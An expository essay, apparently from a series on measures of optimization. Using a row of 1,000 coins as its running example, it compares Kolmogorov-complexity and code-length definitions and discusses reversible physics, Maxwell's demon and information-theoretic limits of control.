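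A reference machine that makes all ordinary programs much longer can make complexity match a model's code lengths, which conditional complexity can't do. Let V again have two modes. If the program begins with a 1, V decodes the rest with Shannon's code for some computable target model M2. If it begins with 7,000 zeros, V runs the rest as U would. When M2 is the 0.99 model for heads, no row of 1,000 coins has a code longer than 6,644 bits, so a program that decodes the row is always shorter than the 7,000 zeros alone. The complexity of every row on V is therefore its code length under M2, rounded up, plus one. On this machine, Altair's formula gives the same falls in code length as M2 to within a bit, and a row of all tails is now the most complex.

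We can do this for any computable M2 that gives every row some probability, so for a system of fixed size we can choose the machine as freely as the target. That freedom is limited when the system grows. If we keep the same machine and extend M2 to longer rows, a row of a million tails has a code of 6.64 million bits under M2. Its complexity on V is only a little over 7,000 bits, because V can print the row by running a short program for U. Whichever machine we choose, there is a fixed limit to how many bits it can add to the complexity of simple states.

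The choice of M2 has no such limit. For turning all tails to all heads, the 0.99 model for heads and the corresponding model for tails give results that differ by more than 13 bits per coin, however many coins there are. M2 can also give a state probability zero, so that no code for it exists. The choice of M2 is therefore much freer than the choice of machine, but it is also easier to check. Anyone who applies Wentworth's formula has to write down M2, so a reader can object to the target, whereas Altair's proposal doesn't specify a machine for a reader to assess.

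### Writing a physical state as a string

K applies to strings, but coins and ice cubes aren't strings, so someone has to decide how to write them down. Grünwald and Vitányi remark that we can encode observations from any alphabet in binary in a "theory neutral" way. That is reasonable for converting letters to bits, but describing a physical object in letters involves more choice.

So far we have written 0 for heads and 1 for tails. A locksmith testing a lock might find it more natural to write 0 for each coin that matches the key and 1 for each coin that doesn't. In that notation, r becomes a string of 1,000 zeros, and all heads becomes an irregular string with a 1 wherever the key has tails. On the same reference machine, turning all heads into r now lowers the complexity by about 950 bits instead of raising it by about 950.

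The invariance theorem covers this change because a program can convert either notation into the other. A computable recoding changes complexity by at most a constant that depends on the recoding. Here the conversion program must contain the key, so the constant is about 1,000 bits, which is again too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about a row of this size.

Many encodings also leave out details, so they can't be converted back. In *The Coffee Automaton*, Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) simulated cream mixing into coffee on a two-dimensional grid. They wanted a measure that would start low, rise during mixing and fall once the liquids had mixed. They proposed the complexity of a coarse-grained state, which records the grid only approximately, because the jumbled particles of a thorough mixture take many bits to describe exactly. They proved that this coarse-grained complexity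 never becomes large if the particles don't interact.

Suppose we divide the row of 1,000 coins into ten blocks of 100 and record the number of heads in each block, rounded to the nearest 50. A random toss almost always gives 50 in every block, and all heads gives 100 in every block. Both records are simple, so turning the toss into all heads hardly changes the complexity of the record, although the complexity of the exact row falls by nearly 1,000 bits. A coarse record can't be much more complex than the exact row, since a short program can compute the record from the row, but it can be simpler by any amount.

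What to leave out depends on what someone cares about, and Yudkowsky makes this part of his account in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He describes optimization as moving entropy out of the variables a person cares about and into others the person doesn't, such as the waste heat from a brain. Total entropy falls only relative to that person's preferences. Under the state-complexity definition, leaving the waste heat out of the string has the same effect, but the choice looks like a matter of notation.

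### Probabilities in the world or in the mind

Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued at length about whether a measure of optimization can avoid depending on somebody's point of view. Garrett Baker objected to the probabilities in Yudkowsky's measure, arguing that for someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimizer. He compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world, and doubted that anyone could build an atomic theory on such a definition.

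The tidying robot example was a reply to Baker, since the robot's 11 bits depend only on what would have happened without it. The score even rises as we become more certain that the empty room would have stayed untidy. If the chance of a tidy room were 1 in 1,048,576 instead of 1 in 2,048, the score would be 20 bits.

The reply answers Baker's complaint as he stated it, but complete knowledge causes a different problem. Someone who knew exactly what would have happened in the empty room would give tidiness a probability of 0 or 1, which would make the robot's score infinite or zero. The commenter who proposed the example accepted that the measure can't use probabilities of zero. Another reader objected that, with full information, the world can go only one way, and that the baseline exists in somebody's mind.

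The robot's defender suggested replacing the imagined world with a controlled experiment that sets up two identical messy rooms and puts the robot in only one. Many such trials would give a frequency rather than a belief. But somebody still has to decide which rooms count as the same, and the frequency depends on that choice, because hotel rooms become tidy without a robot far more often than teenagers' bedrooms do.

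Another comment linked the problem to thermodynamics. On a view the commenter attributed to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, the large-scale states of matter reflect our uncertainty about its details. This seems to imply that an ice cube melts because we become more uncertain about it, which sounds wrong. The commenter expected there to be a way to talk about the correct baseline but thought it would be tricky to find. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, so the probabilities should differ, but working them out is close to the problem that a measure of optimization was supposed to solve.

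Altair answered this comment by appealing to Kolmogorov complexity, arguing that the ice cube's lower complexity is a fact about the world and not about our model of it.

Elsewhere in the comments, another reader argued that every measure needs a prior. Suppose the laws of physics continue to hold in one possible outcome and break in countless different ways in the others. If we only count outcomes, anything that leaves the laws of physics alone has hit a tiny target and gets enormous credit. We therefore need probabilities for what would have happened anyway. The reader predicted that a measure that appears to avoid them will turn out to be equivalent to some choice of prior while "pretending it is 'objective'".

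*Optimisation Measures*, a post published three months later, keeps the baseline and makes it explicit. One of its proposals scores an action by the smallest KL divergence from a default distribution needed to achieve an expected utility at least as high as the action's. The score uses utilities only to rank options, so it doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale α, but it still requires someone to choose the default distribution.

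### What the theorem supports

As Altair says, K doesn't depend on what anyone knows. This follows from its definition, without the invariance theorem, since learning how a freezer works doesn't change the length of any program. Baker's complaint doesn't apply to Wentworth's definition either, because M2 is a target, not a belief. If someone can predict exactly how a worker will leave the coins, their M1 gives one row probability 1. If that row is all heads, its code under the 0.99 model still takes 14.5 bits, compared with about 3,329 for the tossed row that the worker would otherwise have left.

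The theorem supports the claim that the choice of machine hardly matters for an ice cube. Melting 18 grams of ice at 0 °C raises its entropy by about 22 joules per kelvin, or 3.8 bits per molecule, for a total of about 2.3 × 10^24 bits. If typical samples of ice and water differ in complexity by about as much, the two machines could rank them differently only if at least one of the interpreters between them were around 10^24 bits long.

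The "if" matters, however. Nobody can compute the complexity of a particular ice cube, so our reason for thinking it lower than that of water is the theorem that average complexity is close to entropy for any simple probability model. The comparison may be a fact about the world, but our evidence for it comes from probabilities. (An ice cube that melts in perfect isolation is a harder case, because its exact state follows from the earlier one.)

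Altair added that a state of lower complexity is more knowable, since we can observe fewer bits and predict more of the state. This is true only for someone who can find the short program. A row of coins produced by a cryptographic generator can have low complexity, yet no feasible method can predict the rest from the coins already seen.

K does contain a hidden prior. By the coding theorem, K(x) is the code length of x under the universal distribution m, which is a prior over strings. The invariance theorem limits how much this prior can vary between machines. Adding a bits turns any program for V into a program for U, so U's universal distribution gives each string at least 2^(−a) times the probability that V's does, and the same holds in reverse with b. For changes as large as melting ice, the choice of machine therefore makes little difference.

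Altair's formula uses the earlier state as its baseline, and m isn't a prior over what would have happened without the optimizer. Suppose a hotel's cleaners always tidy a room at noon, and one day a robot does it at eleven. If a tidy room is simpler than a messy one, the robot gets full credit for the fall in complexity, although the room would have been tidy by noon anyway. With this baseline, everything that happens to a system counts as optimization or its reverse, and the invariance theorem doesn't justify that choice.

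Consistency between reference machines also doesn't show that a fall in complexity is the right thing to measure. Wiping a disk lowers its complexity on any two machines with interpreters of reasonable length, but it also destroys the photographs stored there.

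## What reversible physics allows each definition to count

Wiping a disk turns many different contents into the same blank state. Classical mechanics is reversible, so two different states of an isolated system can't lead to the same later state. A disk can still go blank, but the change must leave enough traces outside it, for instance in the motion of air molecules, to determine what it used to contain.

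### A reversible law for the coins

Suppose the row of 1,000 coins is an isolated world with its own law. At each clock tick, all coins whose left-hand neighbor shows tails turn over at the same moment. The first coin has no left-hand neighbor, so it never turns. We can run this law backwards. The first coin shows what it showed before, so we know whether the second coin turned. From that we can work out the second coin's earlier side, and therefore whether the third coin turned, and so on along the row.

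Let f be this law or any other reversible one. After one tick, the row f(x) has the probability that x had before. The outcome model M1 has the same probabilities assigned to different rows, so its entropy H(M1) doesn't change. For moving particles, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, cite Liouville's theorem, which implies that the entropy of a distribution over exact positions and momenta stays constant.

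Kolmogorov complexity stays nearly constant too. A program can print f(x) by first computing x and then applying f. It can also print x from f(x), by trying every row until it finds the one that f turns into f(x). Running the law for t ticks adds only the number t to either program, so

|K(state after t ticks) − K(state at the start)| ≤ K(f) + K(t) + O(1).

K(t) is tiny for any time that has passed so far. Ebtekar and Hutter count time in Planck units, which are about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds long. The universe is less than 2^203 units old, and a number of that size can be written in fewer than 219 bits, plus a constant. They also assume that the laws of physics have a short program.

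The bound would be wrong without K(t). Suppose the row is a binary number, with heads as 0 and tails as 1, and the law adds 1 at each tick, returning to all heads after all tails. This law is simple and reversible, and it eventually brings every row to all heads, which lowers the complexity of a typical toss by nearly 1,000 bits. But the number of ticks needed is itself a typical number of about 1,000 binary digits, so K(t) is also about 1,000 bits. At one tick per Planck time, the wait would typically be more than 2^795 times the present age of the universe.

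### What can still change in a closed world

A reversible law allows more optimization under the expected-code definition, because it fixes the entropy of M1 but not its divergence from M2. Suppose the isolated row starts with all tails, and M2 gives each coin probability 0.99 of heads. The code length is 6,644 bits. After one tick of the neighbor law, the first coin still shows tails and the other 999 show heads, so the code length is about 21 bits. The starting row was certain, so the entropy is zero before and after the tick. The fall of 6,623 bits therefore comes entirely from the divergence, while the complexity hardly changes.

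This improvement doesn't last, because any reversible law with finitely many states must eventually return each state to itself. Here, the row is back at all tails after 1,024 ticks. If the coins start as a fair toss, the law doesn't help on average either, since all rows are equally likely at every tick and the expected code length stays at 3,329 bits. A closed reversible world therefore can't satisfy Flint's description, in which a wide range of starting points leads to a small target.

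The entropy also sets a lower limit on the expected code length. Suppose someone tosses the first 500 coins and leaves the last 500 showing tails. The entropy is 500 bits and the expected code length is about 4,987 bits. A reversible law that turns over the last 500 coins lowers the expected code length to about 1,672 bits. The best reversible law would send the 2^500 equally likely rows to the 2^500 rows with the fewest tails. Those rows average about 112 tails, so the expected code length would be roughly 750 bits.

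Under the state-complexity definition, no noticeable optimization can happen in a closed world with a simple law, whatever its starting state, unless the elapsed time takes many bits to describe. We can only use that definition on part of a world, such as the coins without the person who turns them.

### Rounding and the second law

When ice melts in a sealed box of warm air, entropy increases, by the second law of thermodynamics. This is puzzling if the complexity of the box's exact state hardly changes, because the water and cooler air together would be about as simple as the ice and warm air were.

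Ebtekar and Hutter resolve this by dividing the possible positions and momenta into small cells and recording only which cell the system is in. This rounding leaves out digits that later affect which cell the system enters, so its movement from cell to cell looks random.

They illustrate this with a simplified multibaker map, which combines a visible state with an endless list of hidden digits that are random at the start. At each step the next hidden digit moves to the front, and a fixed reversible rule acts on that digit and the visible state. If the visible state is our row of coins, the rule might swap the digit with the next coin. The system is deterministic and reversible, but after 1,000 swaps a row of all heads has become a random sequence of heads and tails.

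The general result needs the movement between cells to be a Markov process, in which the probability of the next cell depends only on the present one. For cells of equal size, the algorithmic second law then states that, with probability greater than 1 − δ,

K(earlier cell) − K(later cell) < K(elapsed time) + log₂ 1/δ + O(1).

With δ = 2^(−1000), the largest allowed fall over any period up to the age of the universe is about 1,219 bits plus a constant, or roughly 10^(−20) joules per kelvin. No comparable limit applies to increases, so the rounded state of the box can become far more complex as the ice melts. (For cells of unequal size, Ebtekar and Hutter add the logarithm of the cell's volume to K.)

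The Markov assumption is the weak point. Multibaker maps satisfy it exactly, but Ebtekar and Hutter say that which realistic systems satisfy it even approximately is an open problem. If the assumption holds, then under the state-complexity definition the exact state of the world undergoes almost no optimization, and its rounded state undergoes mostly the reverse.

### Maxwell's demon and the coins

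Part of a world can become simpler if the rest takes up the complexity. The standard example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a small door between two halves of a box of gas. It lets molecules pass only from left to right, until all of them are on the right. As Daniel C explains, the demon's memory must then contain a record of which side each molecule started on, because a molecule now on the right could have started on either side, and under reversible laws the present state must determine which. The sorting seems to violate the second law only if this record is left out.

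Ebtekar and Hutter reduce the demon's work to two reversible steps. With our coins, the memory starts blank and the row is x:

(blank, x) → (x, x) → (x, all heads).

The demon first copies the row into memory, then uses the copy to decide which coins to turn over. A short program can carry out either step, so the combined complexity of the memory and coins stays close to K(x). For a typical toss, about 1,000 bits move from the coins to the memory.

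The demon can't finish by blanking the memory in the same way. Blanking it for every x would merge 2^1000 states into one, which isn't reversible. A reversible step could blank it for one typical x, but the step's description would have to contain about 1,000 bits of information about x.

Daniel C distinguishes three ways for an agent to lower the entropy of a subsystem:

- **Waste heat.** The agent can release the entropy into the environment. By Landauer's principle, blanking a bit of memory at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, so blanking a record of 1,000 random coins releases at least 3 × 10^(−18). Ebtekar and Hutter prove a version for individual states, in which the fall in K sets the minimum heat, apart from small fluctuations.
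- **Measurement.** The agent can move the entropy into its own memory, as the demon does.
- **Existing mutual information.** If the agent's memory already contains a copy of the subsystem's state, the agent can use it to clear the subsystem without adding entropy anywhere. If the coins show r and the demon has yesterday's record, the demon can go from (r, r) to (r, all heads). The complexity of the pair stays at about 1,000 bits.

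Measurement takes less memory if the demon compresses what it records. A demon built for rows of 1,000 coins can store "alternating, starting with heads" in a few bits. With 5,000 blank cells, it can clear five typical rows but a very large number of alternating ones. The table shows how much memory the demon needs to clear one row, using the run-length compressor described earlier and writing g for the length of the pseudorandom generator's program.

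| Row before clearing | Memory with the best compression | Memory with the run-length compressor | Fall in code length, target all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tails | a few bits | 20 | 6,629 |
| Alternating | a few bits | 1,001 | 3,315 |
| Pseudorandom, 128-bit seed | at most about 128 + g | about 1,135 | about 3,315 |
| Typical toss | about 1,000 | about 1,135 | about 3,315 |

The fall in code length doesn't measure how much entropy has to go into memory or heat. When the demon clears a tossed row, the expected code length falls by 3,315 bits, but only 1,000 of those bits are entropy that has to go there. The other 2,315 bits are a fall in divergence, which doesn't require any memory or heat. Turning a row of all tails into all heads gives the largest fall in the table and requires almost no memory.

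Setting a tossed row to r takes as much memory as clearing it. The demon can clear the row first and then copy r from the record onto the coins:

(record r, coins x, memory blank) → (r, all heads, x) → (r, r, x).

About 1,000 bits end up in memory, although the coins are no simpler than before. In the earlier defense of the state-complexity definition, the coins and record together lost these same bits.

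### Is the capacity to do work objective?

Daniel C argues that entropy should be an objective property of a state. Entropy is supposed to measure a system's capacity to do work, which he equates with its capacity to optimize. The demon's capacity depends on its free memory, which doesn't change when an onlooker changes their mind about the memory's contents. He therefore measures the contents by their Kolmogorov complexity. The demon can free some memory by compressing the contents if they are compressible, but otherwise it has only the unused cells.

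On this account, Shannon entropy determines the expected capacity for work when the state comes from a known distribution P, because average complexity equals entropy, up to a constant, if the machine already has P. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. A calculation from Shannon entropy gives about half a charge's worth of work, but the robot will do either a full charge's worth or none. If a machine produces an alternating row half the time and a random toss otherwise, the entropy is about 501 bits, but the demon will need either a few bits of memory or about 1,000.

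It also matters that P is known. If a process always produces r, its entropy is zero, but a demon can clear the row without increasing entropy elsewhere only if it has a copy of r, which takes 1,000 bits to store. Ebtekar and Hutter point out that knowledge must be physically stored in a brain or other memory before anyone can use it. Daniel C uses this to explain why the demon's capacity seems to depend on our beliefs: when we learn what its memory contains, we acquire a physical record that could help to clear it.

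This is a good explanation, but it makes capacity depend on both the row and the demon's memory. A demon with yesterday's record needs no extra memory to clear r, while one without it needs about 1,000 bits. The row's complexity K(r) is the same in both cases, so the relevant quantity is K(r | memory), which Ebtekar and Hutter call a subjective entropy, from the demon's point of view. It doesn't depend on an onlooker's beliefs.

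More seriously, the demon has to find the short program, and no general method can do that. A physical demon without the seed will fill about 1,000 cells for the pseudorandom row, just as it would for a typical toss. So K gives the memory needed in principle, but a real demon may need far more.

Ebtekar and Hutter acknowledge this limit but argue for using K anyway. Suppose we used a computable measure instead, such as the size of a compressed file. A demon with the seed could run the generator to make a second copy of the pseudorandom row, use that copy to turn all the coins to heads, and then run the generator backwards to remove the copy. The row's measured entropy would fall by about 1,000 bits without a matching rise anywhere. More generally, any measure for which a program could find states of provably high entropy would allow such a fall, and so would not obey a second law. This is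 a strong reason to use K in a law about everything reversible processes can do, but it doesn't make K a measure of what a particular demon can do in the time it has.

The step from work to optimization is also doubtful. Ebtekar and Hutter describe an "information engine" that runs on compressible strings. It uses up zeros in its memory to clear a place in its surroundings and copies its genome there. It then swaps its waste for a compressible string and compresses that to get more zeros. For this engine, low complexity is fuel. A blank disk is fuel in the same sense and so is useful for many purposes, but the owner of the lost photographs has not achieved any of them. A demon also needs the key, as well as blank memory, to set a lock.

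The remaining premise is that the choice of computer makes little difference. Ebtekar and Hutter consider two computers that each need a 12-gibibyte interpreter to imitate the other, which is much larger than any practical interpreter they know of. Any system's entropy would still differ by no more than 10^(−12) joules per kelvin between the two. That difference is negligible for a glass of water, but 12 gibibytes is about 100 billion bits, which is more than ten times the capacity of the disk in our earlier example and 100 million times that of the coins.

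Real interpreters are much shorter. To exclude machines with particular strings built in, Ebtekar and Hutter propose that a realistic computer has a microscopic control head that works on long tapes and is too small to contain much data. They hope to make this argument rigorous. Until someone does, their claim is well supported for large amounts of matter, but not for a few thousand bits of a demon's memory.

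### What a controller gains by looking

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a controller can gain by observing the system it controls. Let X be the system's initial state and C the controller's setting, which determines what it does. An open-loop controller chooses C blindly, while a closed-loop controller measures X first. The measurement provides I(X; C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X, C) bits of mutual information. The theorem is

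ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where ΔH_closed is the fall in the system's entropy and ΔH_open is the largest fall that blind control can achieve.

The proof applies conservation of entropy to the system and everything else that affects it. If B is the state of everything else, and a prime marks the later states, then

H(X) − H(X′) = [H(B′) − H(B)] + I(X; B) − I(X′; B′).

Daniel C's three methods all appear in this equation. Waste heat and measurement raise the entropy of B, and an agent with existing mutual information uses up some of I(X; B).

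The worker who turns a fixed list of coins is a blind controller, and leaves the entropy of a tossed row at 1,000 bits. A worker who sees 300 of the coins can set those to heads and lower the entropy by 300 bits, one for each coin seen. Touchette and Lloyd give the one-coin version of this example. A blind controller does better if its actions can merge states. A magnet that pulls every coin to heads lowers the row's entropy by 1,000 bits without any measurement. This is possible because the coins' earlier positions affect the heat released.

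For a particular starting distribution, one bit of information can lower the final entropy by more than one bit. Suppose we toss four coins and have a magnet with two settings. One setting pulls the last three coins to heads only if the first shows heads, and the other does so only if the first shows tails. If we choose a setting without looking, it works half the time and lowers the entropy from 4 bits to 2.5. If we look at the first coin and choose the right setting, the entropy falls to 1 bit, so one bit of information has lowered it by a further 1.5 bits.

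This is consistent with the theorem because Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, define ΔH_open as a maximum over all initial distributions. If the first coin always showed heads, a blind controller could lower the entropy by 3 bits, so the theorem allows a fall of up to 4 bits.

A bit of information doesn't lower the expected code length by a fixed amount. When the worker sees one tossed coin and sets it to heads, the expected code length falls by 3.3 bits under the 0.99 model and by about 10 bits under the 0.999999 model. Taking the maximum fall over all initial distributions wouldn't give a useful limit, because the largest fall comes from turning all tails to all heads, which a worker can do without looking if the row always starts as all tails.

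Also in 2000, English, in *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function*, proved a limit for individual strings. He considered programs that search for good values of a function. The function is a string x that lists all its values, and the program reads every value in an order of its own choosing and writes them out as a string y. Different functions always give different outputs, so

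|K(x) − K(y)| ≤ K(program) + O(1),

if the machine already has the length of the strings. The proof uses the same search through all inputs as our bound for reversible laws, and it applies to any one-to-one program, not only those that reorder values.

English's limit needs no probability distribution. It depends on the information a program contains from the start, whereas Touchette and Lloyd's limit depends on the information a controller gathers. The worker with the list can turn one particular tossed row into all heads because the list contains about 1,000 bits. The demon can do this to any row with a short program, because English's limit applies to the coins and memory together, and their joint complexity barely changes.

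For the coins alone, Ebtekar and Hutter derive an algorithmic counterpart of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. If a demon with a short program and initially blank memory records a measurement m of the row x and then reversibly turns the row into y, then, apart from small corrections and rare fluctuations,

K(x) − K(y) ≤ K(x) + K(m) − K(x, m).

The right-hand side is the algorithmic mutual information between the row and the measurement. If the demon records 300 coins from a typical toss, it can lower the row's complexity by about 300 bits.

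None of these limits determines how well a search succeeds. English shows that almost all functions are easy to optimize, because a random list of values has many good ones, spread evenly. Suppose a function has 2^32 values in random order. A program that reads a million of them will fail to find one in the top 0.001% only about once in 22,000 runs. A short program can do this and leave the complexity of the list almost unchanged.
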